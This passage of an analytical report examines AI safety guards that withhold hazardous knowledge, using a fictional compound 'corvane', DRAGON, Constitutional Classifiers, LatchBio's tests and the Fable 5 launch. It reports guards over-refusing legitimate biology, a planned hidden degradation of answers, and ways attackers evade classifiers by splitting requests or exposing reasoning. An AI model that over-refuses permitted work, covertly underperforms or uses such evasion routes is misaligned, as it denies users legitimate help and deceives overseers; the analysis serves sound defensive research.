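The record should list refused questions separately from answered ones. A refusal gives the user little or nothing, so it shouldn't count as a piece they hold, although the question may be evidence of what they want. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested did not distinguish well between refused and answered requests. With most of the models, monitors told to judge the assistant's actions still flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the assistant had refused at the first harmful step. The researchers count those flags as false alarms. A developer looking for harmful intentions might want some of them, but one refused question from a curious potter is poor grounds for restricting an account.

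### Other people and other companies

OpenAI recognises in its cybersecurity planning that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. A record tied to one account covers only some of those steps. The problem is worse when another company builds an app on OpenAI's models, because thousands of people may reach the model through one business account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier for each end user, such as a scrambled version of an email address. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, these identifiers don't carry over between sessions or between its different programming interfaces, so the company has to send the same one with every request.

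Pooling everyone's questions into one record would catch people who split their questions between accounts, but it would be absurdly restrictive. A potter would ask for P on the first day, and from then on the guard would have to refuse Q to everyone. A narrower approach is to link only accounts that seem to belong to the same person or group, which requires the developer to collect more information about its users.

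A developer's record of past answers doesn't include what a user learned from another company's model or a library. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) called for deeper cooperation between experts and governments to find problems "that no single organization could catch alone". Companies could share warnings about particular users, but a mistaken warning would then affect a legitimate user, such as an inspector, on other services too.

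Because of these gaps, a developer shouldn't rely on a record if P and Q together could kill many people. It should withhold Q from everybody and accept the 310 refusals a month. The record is better suited to pairs that could do limited harm, where refusing 300 extra potters would be worse than an occasional miss.

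## Building a guard that applies the rules

A specification has no effect until a program compares it with a real question. Suppose grey powder in the corvane treatment means that the fifth step ended too early, and a person working on the treatment writes, "The second heating left it grey. Should I have kept it in longer?" The question doesn't mention corvane, the treatment or a step number, but it asks how to correct the fifth step, which the specification withholds. Potters also heat things twice and get grey results, so the guard can't block every question that sounds like this one.

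### Three ways to recognise a withheld subject

The simplest guard compares each new question with a store of example questions and blocks it if it is similar enough to one of them. The developer can extend the guard in a minute by adding an example. But the store doesn't record why each example is there, so the guard can only measure how similar a question is to the examples.

A trained classifier estimates the probability that a question is harmful, based on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It can catch harmful questions worded unlike any of its examples. But it gives no reasons for its estimates, and the developer has to retrain it when the rules change.

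A reasoning guard reads the question together with a written policy, works through the policy step by step and gives a verdict. The developer can change its behaviour by editing the policy. It is usually the slowest and most expensive of the three, because it writes out its reasoning every time.

| Method | What it compares the question with | What happens to the grey-powder question |
|---|---|---|
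| Similarity | Stored questions | It passes, because no stored question is close |
| Trained classifier | Patterns learned from labelled examples | It gets some probability, which is hard to predict unless the training examples included questions like it |
| Reasoning | The written specification | The guard blocks it if the specification explains what grey powder means and the guard makes the connection |

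The classifier's answer is the hardest to interpret. A classifier scores every question, even one unlike anything in its training examples, so the developer can't tell from a low score alone whether the question is harmless or unfamiliar.

### How DRAGON combines them

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, use parts of all three methods to protect a model without changing its weights. The ICLR machine-learning conference accepted *DRAGON* as a poster in 2026. For hazardous knowledge, it works in four steps:

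1. **Store.** For each question the model should no longer answer, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes four rephrasings, and the system keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. It stores no answers.
2. **Score.** When a user asks something, the system adds a classifier's vote to two measures of similarity to the stored questions.
3. **Threshold.** If the total is above a set level, the system treats the question as one to withhold. Otherwise the question goes to the model unchanged.
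4. **Instructions.** For a flagged question, the system looks up the relevant safety policy, and a guard model writes reasoning instructions that fit the question. The protected model receives these along with the question, and should then refuse.

The score is a simple sum:

score = vote + closest BERTScore + ROUGE-L

The vote is 1 if the classifier's probability is above a threshold of its own, and 0 if it isn't. BERTScore compares the meanings of two texts, word by word in context. ROUGE-L measures how much wording they share in the same order. Here is how the sum might come out for three questions, with invented numbers and a threshold of 1.4:

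| Question | Vote | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many minutes should the fourth step take? | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| How many minutes should the second firing take? | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| The second heating left it grey. Should I have kept it in longer? | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The system blocks the first question and correctly passes the second, which is about glazes. It also passes the grey-powder question, which it should have blocked. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the system would start blocking the glaze question long before the grey-powder question. Only the classifier's vote, which would raise the total to 1.5, could get the grey-powder question blocked. DRAGON therefore depends on its classifier to catch any fragment that resembles nothing in the store.

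The guard model writes its reasoning after the score has determined whether to withhold, so the reasoning affects only how well the protected model refuses.

DRAGON lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, on the WMDP biology questions from 73.1% to 26.2%, where guessing scores 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 68.0%. RMU, an unlearning method, lowered the same model's biology score only to 66.8%, and its MMLU score dropped to 59.9%. RMU did far better on some other models, and on Yi-34B it lowered the biology score to 30.6%, slightly below DRAGON's 31.5%.

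DRAGON gets its low scores by instructing the model to refuse, which the model mostly does, so in Dingeto's terms the knowledge is concealed rather than erased. When Wang and colleagues tried a well-known jailbreak on a protected model, it still worked 17% of the time, compared with 76% without protection.

### What the detection scores leave out

Wang and colleagues also tested the detector by itself against two others. One was a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The other was a yes-or-no question put to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The table shows the share of WMDP questions each flagged.

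| Detector | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGON | 98.9% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 84.2% | 78.2% | 79.4% |

DRAGON comes first only on biology. GPT-4o's perfect score on chemistry seems less impressive because its instructions asked whether each question was "appropriate for a general college biology or computer science exam", so a chemistry question could get a "no" just for being about chemistry.

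A bigger problem with the table is that it covers only questions a detector is supposed to catch, so a detector that flagged every question would score 100% in all three columns.

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues test the detector for false alarms on 400 short factual questions from SimpleQA and 400 everyday instructions from Alpaca, two collections unrelated to hazardous knowledge. It wrongly flagged 11% of the SimpleQA questions and 5% of the Alpaca instructions. Wang and colleagues describe this as a low rate, but a search assistant that treated one trivia question in nine as a possible weapons query would not stay in use for long. The appendix gives no such figures for the other two detectors, so these tests don't show which of the three is best overall.

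The unchanged MMLU score might seem to show that false alarms are rare. However, the classifier's harmless training examples came from MMLU too. It had learned what harmless questions look like from the same test that then measured whether it left harmless questions alone. SimpleQA and Alpaca were new to it, and it did worse on them. (The main text says this classifier is a fine-tuned Llama model, while the appendix says it is RoBERTa, so it is not entirely clear what produced the results.)

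WMDP is also an odd target for a guard because its biology questions cover harmless facts that are closely related to hazardous ones. A detector that flags 98.9% of these questions is broad enough to include those harmless facts. That is fine for comparing research methods, but in a real guard it would be like blocking the damp limit for corvane because it is closely related to the treatment.

The results on reworded questions are more encouraging. The detector flagged 96% of WMDP questions after GPT-4o had paraphrased them, 97% when they were reduced to keywords and short phrases, and 95% when they contained misspellings and odd characters. So DRAGON is good at recognizing a known question that has been reworded. But the reworded questions were still requests for the same information as the originals, whereas the grey-powder question is a request for a piece of that information that nobody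 thought to store.

### A cheap screen and a stronger judge

DRAGON runs its whole detector on every question, which took about a third of a second for each MMLU question. A company with many millions of users wants to use less compute on the harmless majority. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a lightweight screen checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger judge that needs more compute. The screen can be set to flag exchanges readily, because a false alarm only makes the user wait a little longer.

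Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The classifiers never read the rules themselves. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and refused another 0.38% of harmless queries.

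The first generation used separate classifiers for the question and the answer, and attackers learned to word an exchange so that neither half looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, which is about half the rate. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the new rate is based on only two weaknesses and the two designs protected different models.

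Reading both halves of an exchange together took 50% more compute, and the cascade was a way to offset that increase. The screen was about a third of the judge's size, used about a third of its compute, and passed roughly 10% of traffic to it. If the judge uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, then for 100 exchanges the screen uses about 33 units and the judge uses 10, for a total of 43 instead of 100. Although the screen uses less compute per exchange, it accounts for 77% of the total because it reads every exchange.

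To shrink that part, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe as the screen. A probe is a very small classifier that uses the activations the main model already produces while writing an answer, so it needs almost no extra computing. In training, they averaged the probe's output over consecutive tokens, because otherwise one token with an extremely high score could flag a whole harmless exchange. The judge combines a probe with a separate classifier, since each catches some things the other misses.

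The finished system adds about 1% to the computing required. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the share of all production traffic that the system flagged in a trial run alongside the live service. If the figure covers all traffic, the rate of false refusals is slightly lower. In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous subject.

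These are the best published results for a guard in real use, and they are far better than one would expect from the DRAGON appendix. Two things limit what they show about withheld knowledge.

The first limit is how the testers scored attacks. They counted a serious weakness only when one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. That threshold is sensible for detecting someone extracting a whole weapons course, but it excludes a person who got one answer about the one step they were missing.

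The other limit is that 0.05% is an average over everyone. Most people never ask an AI model about dangerous biology or chemistry, so the refusals probably fall on a small group. If one exchange in 200 were about biology and all the flags were on those exchanges, the system would flag 10% of them while the overall rate stayed at 0.05%.

In a cascade, the judge also can't catch hazardous questions that the screen misses. If the screen sends the judge 90 of every 100 hazardous questions and the judge catches 90% of those, the system catches 81. Even a perfect judge would raise that only to 90. The ten that the screen misses are likely to include fragments, because a question about grey powder shows few signs of harm for the screen to detect.

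### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for cybersecurity. The first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about cybersecurity. If it is, the second stage, a reasoning guard, classifies the model's response using a written list of threats, and this determines whether the user may see it. The list separates low-risk dual-use help, high-risk dual-use help and plainly harmful actions such as stealing passwords.

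A topic screen handles fragments better than a harm screen does. The potter's storeroom question is obviously about corvane, so a topic screen would send it to the judge, which could compare it with the specification. A harm screen would probably let it pass. But with a topic screen, the judge also has to read every question about glazes. The screen can also miss the grey-powder question, which names no topic, unless it reads the earlier messages in the conversation.

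In an earlier case, OpenAI put a reasoning monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* says the monitor detects prompts about dangerous biological and chemical materials and instructs the models to withhold advice. People trying to break the system spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations for it, and it blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in tests, according to Nerds Chalk. Like DRAGON's detection table, the 98.7% figure covers only prompts that the monitor should block, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor blocks harmless ones.

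It is also out of date, because OpenAI no longer has o3 or o4-mini in production. According to the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI applied the biology safeguards described in its earlier GPT-5 card. The GPT-5.4 card gives no accuracy figures for either stage of the cybersecurity monitor. OpenAI also uses human review for biology, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the monitor's own accuracy.

Newer tests often leave the guard out. GPT-6 Astra has classifiers in addition to its own training to refuse, but the jailbreak scores OpenAI published in September 2026 are for the model without them. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, examined GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biology filter switched off. Testing a model this way is useful because it shows what would happen if the guard failed, but it doesn't show how often the guard fails.

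### Guards that react to alarming names

In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* (2026), LatchBio, which makes software for biology laboratories, tested six guards whose weights anyone can download. The test had 40 legitimate research tasks and 33 tasks that hid a biological threat. Each guard classified every task three times, and the majority result counted.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the threats, more than any other guard, but largely because it refused so many tasks of both kinds, including 22 of the 40 legitimate ones. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate tasks but caught only 9% of the threats. Mistral's Shieldstral gives each task a danger score, and the developer chooses the cutoff. No cutoff could have made it useful, because when a random threat from LatchBio's test was compared with a random legitimate task, Shieldstral scored the legitimate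 one as more dangerous more often than not.

The legitimate tasks that most guards refused all involved organisms associated with disease. Five of the six guards refused a toolkit for working with *Salmonella*, a project on malaria-carrying mosquitoes and a study of a meningitis virus. Four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio attributes this to the guards' training text, where these names appear next to outbreaks and infections, so that the guards react to the name instead of the request. The kiln question poses the same problem, with the fictional corvane in place of real diseases.

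The labels that some guards attach to their refusals support the explanation. Llama Guard 4 applied the category that covers biological weapons 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to actual threats. It labeled most of the threats it caught "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the task came with a script or a data file. Another guard refused the malaria project as sexual content. A guard that catches threats for reasons like these will miss them when an attacker leaves out the script.

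LatchBio both wrote the tasks and ran the test, and its customers are the sort of people who suffer from false refusals. The sample is also small, and most of the guards were not built for specialist biology. More importantly, the tasks with frightening names also tended to involve real pathogens or powerful techniques, so a guard might have been reacting to those rather than to the names. A cleaner test would use pairs of questions that differ only in the name, so that any change in the verdict would be due to the name. One such pair is "What colour does corvane turn in the kiln?" and "What colour does cobalt turn in the kiln?"

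Pairs like these would also make good training material. Pairs that keep the name but change the request, like the kiln question and the treatment question, are just as useful. Anthropic similarly suggests training its own classifiers on examples created to target the exact boundary between allowed and forbidden content. A classifier whose harmful examples all mention corvane and whose harmless examples never do will learn to detect the word "corvane", because that word is enough to separate the two sets.

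### What reasoning adds

The little evidence so far on reasoning guards is rather disappointing, although in theory they should solve the problem of names because they can consider what the user is asking for.

In the DRAGON tests, Wang and colleagues measured what reasoning adds after detection by replacing the tailored instructions with a single bland sentence and rerunning the biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.9%, compared with 26.2% with the full instructions and 73.1% with no protection, so about six-sevenths of the drop happened without any tailored reasoning. The reasoning made a bigger difference to the quality of the refusals. It raised the score on a combined measure of how clearly the model refuses and how well it writes from 0.567 to 0.921. Users get a sensible explanation instead of a muddled one, but the reasoning doesn't affect which questions the system flags.

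One of the six guards in LatchBio's test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, decides by reasoning from whatever written policy the developer supplies. LatchBio gave it a one-paragraph policy on biological threats. It caught 8 of the 33 threats and refused 11 of the 40 legitimate tasks, so it was slightly more likely to refuse a legitimate task than a threat.

Because this guard writes out its reasoning, LatchBio could see what went wrong. The reasoning mentioned dual use, the relevant concept, in most attempts. But in 84% of attempts at the hidden threats, it concluded that the task was benign. One of these tasks looked like ordinary crop research, and the guard relied on that description without checking it against the task's data. For the malaria project, the reasoning correctly identified the work as defensive, but interpreted the policy as allowing defensive work only if it gave no meaningful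 help towards a weapon. The guard refused because a specific engineering design might give such help.

Thinking for longer did not reliably help either. On threats, the guard wrote a median of 343 words when it was right and 141 when it was wrong. On legitimate tasks, it wrote a median of 202 words when it was right and 321 when it was wrong. LatchBio suspects that extra reasoning uncovers hidden threats but also gives the guard more chances to abandon a correct answer. Another possibility is that the guard writes more when it is leaning towards a refusal, which would produce the same pattern.

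The policy was partly to blame, because it defined the guard's target as "meaningful uplift", which is only slightly more exact than "dangerous information about corvane". It named no withheld elements and listed no neighbouring tasks, such as diagnostic tests or malaria control. A specification that explicitly allowed malaria control would have left the guard much less room for error. LatchBio's result is therefore evidence against reasoning over a vague policy, but it doesn't show how well the same guard would do with a detailed one.

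It is also the closest public evidence about OpenAI's own monitors, since the GPT-5.4 card describes their second stage as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. But OpenAI's monitor checks the model's answer against a detailed list of threats, while LatchBio's guards were given only the request, which is often harder to judge than an answer.

A simple experiment would settle whether reasoning helps a guard apply a detailed specification. It would run the same questions through one guard, using one specification, with reasoning switched on and then off, and count both misses and false refusals. Neither DRAGON nor LatchBio did this. Until someone does, a developer should assume that reasoning helps mainly where the verdict depends on a written distinction, such as the one between rescuing a damp sack and starting the treatment, and should check even that on its own questions.

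The other objection to reasoning guards is their cost, which can be partly avoided. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) checks every sentence a model writes for facts it is supposed to have forgotten. Maccoby and Wang judged a large model too expensive to run on each sentence, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label example sentences in advance and trained a small RoBERTa classifier on the labels. The classifier reads each sentence along with the user's question and up to two sentences before it, because a sentence like "She wrote it in 1994" means little by itself. They tested this only on facts about invented authors. A developer could use the same approach for corvane by having a reasoning guard and an expert label thousands of questions once, then training a fast classifier on the labels.

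REDaCT also deals with leaks through the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Maccoby and Wang point to earlier work in which a model gave an evasive answer after stating, in its reasoning, the facts it was supposed to have forgotten. If users can see a model's reasoning, the guard has to check it too, along with any of the guard's own reasoning that they can see.

### A guard that never learned the subject

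Suppose the developer has filtered the corvane treatment out of its main model's training data, and builds the guard from the same model to save money. The guard then has to recognise questions about a treatment it has never come across. None of the tests above covered this case, so we have to infer how well each method would do from how it works.

Removing chemistry knowledge from its model would make little difference to a similarity guard. The guard compares wording and general meaning, so it can match "How long should the fourth step last?" with a stored question without identifying the fourth step. It fails on the grey-powder question with or without that knowledge.

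A classifier can relearn the subject from its labelled examples, at least well enough to sort questions. But those examples then contain some of the withheld knowledge, and so does the classifier. Maccoby and Wang's detector, for example, learned to spot forgotten facts by training on sentences that contain them. The developer has to protect such a classifier as carefully as the specification's restricted annex.

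A probe is the most doubtful case, because it reads the main model's own activations. Dingeto read which answer a model internally treated as correct, and found that this signal disappeared after unlearning. A probe for harmful content looks for something broader, and might still detect that a conversation is about making something dangerous. It seems much less likely to detect that a particular temperature matters if the main model has never learned that it does. Filtering may therefore make a probe less effective, so a developer that uses both should test the probe on the filtered model rather than an earlier one.

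A reasoning guard has the best chance because the developer can put the restricted annex into its instructions. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments give some reason to expect this to work, since the filtered models still did well on questions when they were given the relevant passage. If the annex lists grey powder as a sign that the fifth step ended too early, the guard can connect that line to the user's question without having been trained on corvane.

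A guard trained without the chemistry can't easily go beyond the annex. Suppose the annex lists a colour that shows the fifth step ended too early, and a user asks instead about a smell that shows the same thing. An expert would see the connection from general knowledge of the chemistry, but this guard has only the line about colour and would probably let the question through. The annex therefore has to be longer for this guard than for one trained with the chemistry, and whoever writes it has to think of the smells as well as the colours.

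Using a separate, fully trained model as the guard avoids this, but the developer must then keep a model trained on the treatment. Users see only the guard's verdict and never talk to it directly, so the knowledge is harder to extract than it would be from the main model. A thief could still get it by copying the weights, and a user could get it by finding a way to make the guard's reasoning appear in a reply. For corvane, a developer could test both designs on a few hundred fragments that an expert has written and kept out of the annex. If the guard without the knowledge misses only a few more fragments than the guard with it, the developer can do without the separate model.

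## Choosing the threshold and the response

Any kind of guard will sometimes give an uncertain result. Suppose it gives a 3% chance that the grey-powder question is about the corvane treatment and a 97% chance that it is about glazes. Blocking the question would probably just annoy a potter, but answering it might help someone finish the fifth step. The developer has to decide in advance how likely it must be that a question seeks withheld knowledge before the guard blocks it, and what the user gets instead of an answer.

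### When blocking is the cheaper mistake

Let p be the probability that a question seeks withheld knowledge. Let H be the harm of answering it if it does, and C the cost of refusing it if it doesn't. Answering has an expected cost of p × H, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The guard should block when answering costs more:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

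If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false refusal, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%, and the guard should block the grey-powder question. If a miss does only 9 times as much harm, the threshold is 10% and the guard should answer.

H is much smaller than the damage a weapon could do, because most people who ask about the treatment would never use it and one answer rarely determines whether someone succeeds. Suppose one asker in 1,000 means harm, the answer raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point, and success would be as bad as a billion false refusals. Then H is 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 10,000 times C, and the threshold is about 0.01%. Because H depends on how much the answer adds to the chance of success, a fact from an encyclopedia can have a low H even in a deadly subject.

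Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But even rough estimates show that one threshold can't suit both lock-picking and weapons that could kill thousands.

The guard's score also often overstates the probability used in the rule, because developers tend to train classifiers on sets with a far higher share of hazardous questions than real traffic has. Suppose a wording is 1,000 times as common in hazardous questions as in legitimate ones. In a training set that is half hazardous, a question with that wording is 99.9% likely to be hazardous. In live traffic, where perhaps one question in 100,000 is hazardous, it is about 1% likely to be. The developer has to correct the score for this difference before comparing it with the threshold.

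### Ten million questions

Suppose users send 10 million questions, of which 100 seek withheld knowledge. The guard catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, close to the best published false-positive rate for a guard on live traffic. It therefore flags 95 hazardous questions and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so under 2% of its flags are correct.

The developer can add a second judge to recheck each flag, as in a cascade. Suppose this judge keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

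| | Hazardous questions blocked | Legitimate questions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Both judges | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second row assumes that the second judge is no more likely to get a question wrong when the first judge did. That is optimistic if the judges were trained on similar text. If both tend to flag questions containing the word "corvane", the second judge might uphold half of the first judge's false flags, which would leave 2,500 legitimate questions blocked and only 3.5% of the blocks correct. The developer can check this by testing the second judge on the first judge's mistakes instead of on a fresh sample of harmless questions.

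Even if the two judges' errors are independent, adding the second judge isn't always worthwhile. It prevents 4,900 false refusals but lets through about five more hazardous questions, which is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 1,000 times the harm of a false refusal. If a miss does 10,000 times the harm, the developer should block everything the first judge flags, even though 98% of those blocks will be mistakes. The same flags would be very poor grounds for banning accounts, because losing an account harms a person far more than having one question refused.

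Similar arithmetic can justify blocking a whole subject. Suppose one question in 200, or 50,000 in all, is about biology, and these include all the hazardous questions and all the false flags. Blocking every biology question would catch the five hazardous ones that the first judge missed, but it would also refuse another 44,900 legitimate ones. That makes sense only if a miss is at least about 9,000 times as bad as a false refusal, which a company could believe if the hazard is a biological weapon.

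### A limit on false refusals instead

Because H is hard to estimate, a developer might prefer to decide what share of legitimate questions it will accept interfering with. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested this approach on AI assistants for biology. The procedure tries thresholds in steps of 0.05 and picks the lowest at which the system, with high statistical confidence, interferes with no more than 20% of legitimate questions. Refusals, warnings and partial deletions all count as interference. If no threshold qualifies, it returns "infeasible".

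No threshold could qualify for two of the four models in the first study. Their provider, Anthropic, refused 33.1% of one set of legitimate biology questions sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, before Mahato's added guard could act. Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini had no provider refusals. A company that builds its own guard on top of another company's model can't undo earlier refusals by changing its threshold.

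A threshold can also fail on new questions. Two setups using Claude Opus later met the 20% limit on one set of research tasks, but on 104 new pairs of harmless and adversarial questions, Mahato could no longer rule out interference with 52% of the harmless questions in one setup and 41% in the other.

A limit like this is easy to explain and to check, but it leaves out the harm, which is the reason for having a guard. Interfering with one legitimate question in five might be tolerable when the questions are about a deadly pathogen, but it would be ridiculous when they are about locks. So the developer still needs a rough estimate of H to choose the limit.

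### Opposite rules for doubt

The two government systems lead to opposite decisions in doubtful cases. Under the Obama administration's secrecy order, officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and those unsure which level it needs must choose the lower one. An exporter who wrongly decides that an item needs no licence can face fines or prosecution, while one who applies unnecessarily loses some time and perhaps a sale. Exporters therefore tend to treat doubtful items as controlled.

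The difference makes sense given who suffers for each mistake. An official who classifies too much rarely suffers for it, so the order discourages overclassification. An exporter who wrongly releases something faces penalties meant to deter such releases.

False refusals annoy an AI developer's paying customers every day, whereas a catastrophic miss may never happen, and most of the harm would fall on strangers if it did. A developer guided only by commercial pressure would probably set the threshold for refusal too high on the deadliest subjects.

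Experts should decide whether a doubtful element belongs on the withheld list, since they have time to look into it. The secrecy order's presumption of openness suits most of these cases, and under the order, staff also protect a doubtful item while an authorised official decides. The threshold already allows for doubt about what a particular user wants, so a developer that also tells the guard "when in doubt, refuse" counts the same caution twice.

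### The launch and repair of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented case in which Anthropic set a very low threshold and then raised it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 was open to everyone, with classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the user was notified and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

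Before Fable 5, Anthropic blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5 it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups and partly because the model could now do real scientific work. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

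Complaints arrived within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that Fable 5 was refusing customers' harmless questions. An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier blocks school biology more often than virology, but enough to show that it was reacting to the subject.

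Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is compatible with the exam results, because most people weren't asking about biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

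On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both models for another reason, a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It later restored access.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a repaired biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and give doctors more clinical support. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The classifier also still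 caught a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless but that Anthropic considered too similar to hazardous ones.

If the new classifier catches as many hazardous questions as the old one did, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it does, because the announcement gives no miss rate, though Anthropic checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content and dual-use research. A better classifier and a higher threshold both reduce false refusals, but a higher threshold usually lets more hazardous questions through. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the 85% to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim than a fall in all biology fallbacks.

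Still, the repair is encouraging for anyone writing a specification, because much of it consisted of spelling out harmless uses, like the list of neighbouring tasks for corvane.

With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic kept its restrictions on life-science research but loosened those on cybersecurity. Users could now look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them, and the company expected around 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity than it otherwise might have, because the model had become more capable in that field. That choice is consistent with the threshold rule, in which a higher H lowers the threshold.

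Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong biology safeguards. Biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme that Anthropic had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Professional biologists therefore still have to verify who they are to use the model's full abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific work by AI agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The average difference is small, but the Vals AI scores show that an average can reveal very little about one subject.

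### Responses between an answer and a refusal

A user who gets a decent answer from a weaker model loses less than one who gets nothing. Middle responses like this change the best threshold. Suppose a false refusal costs 1 and a miss costs 1,000. Suppose also that a general explanation does 5% of the harm of a full answer when the question is hazardous, and has 30% of the cost of a refusal when it is legitimate. The expected costs are then:

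| Chance that the question is hazardous | Full answer | General explanation | Refusal | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Full answer |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | General explanation |
| 10% | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.9 | Refusal |

If the guard can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse above about 0.1%. If it can also give a general explanation, it should answer fully below about 0.03%, give the general explanation between there and about 1.4%, and refuse above that. Adding this third option means the guard should intervene more often but refuse less often.

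A general explanation works when what a legitimate user needs can be separated from the hazardous part. For the grey-powder question, the model could explain why glazes turn grey and leave out anything specific to the treatment. If someone asks for the temperature of the fourth step, the number is the whole answer, so there is no general explanation to give. The guard also has to check the explanation, because the model may add the missing detail to make the answer more helpful.

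Sending the question to a less capable model works better for withholding abilities than for withholding facts. Opus 5 can't match Fable 5 at complex biology, so the fallback reduces what a malicious user gets. But an older model may still be able to give the temperature of the fourth step, and the developer would have to withhold it there too. A fallback can also end in another refusal. Mahato found that models including Opus 4.8, which answered for Fable 5 at launch, refused about a third of legitimate biology questions. And software developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got an outright refusal unless they had switched the fallback on, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

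Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic also planned, at launch, to give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. The plan caused an outcry, and Anthropic dropped it within days. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the company explained that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false alarms, whereas a visible one takes time to make robust because people can probe it. It called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

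For corvane, hidden degradation would be worse than a visible response, although Anthropic was right that visible responses, like refusals, reveal something about the boundary. A potter who unknowingly gets a bad storage limit could be hurt. People also can't report a false refusal they don't know about, so the developer loses the complaints it needs to correct the guard.

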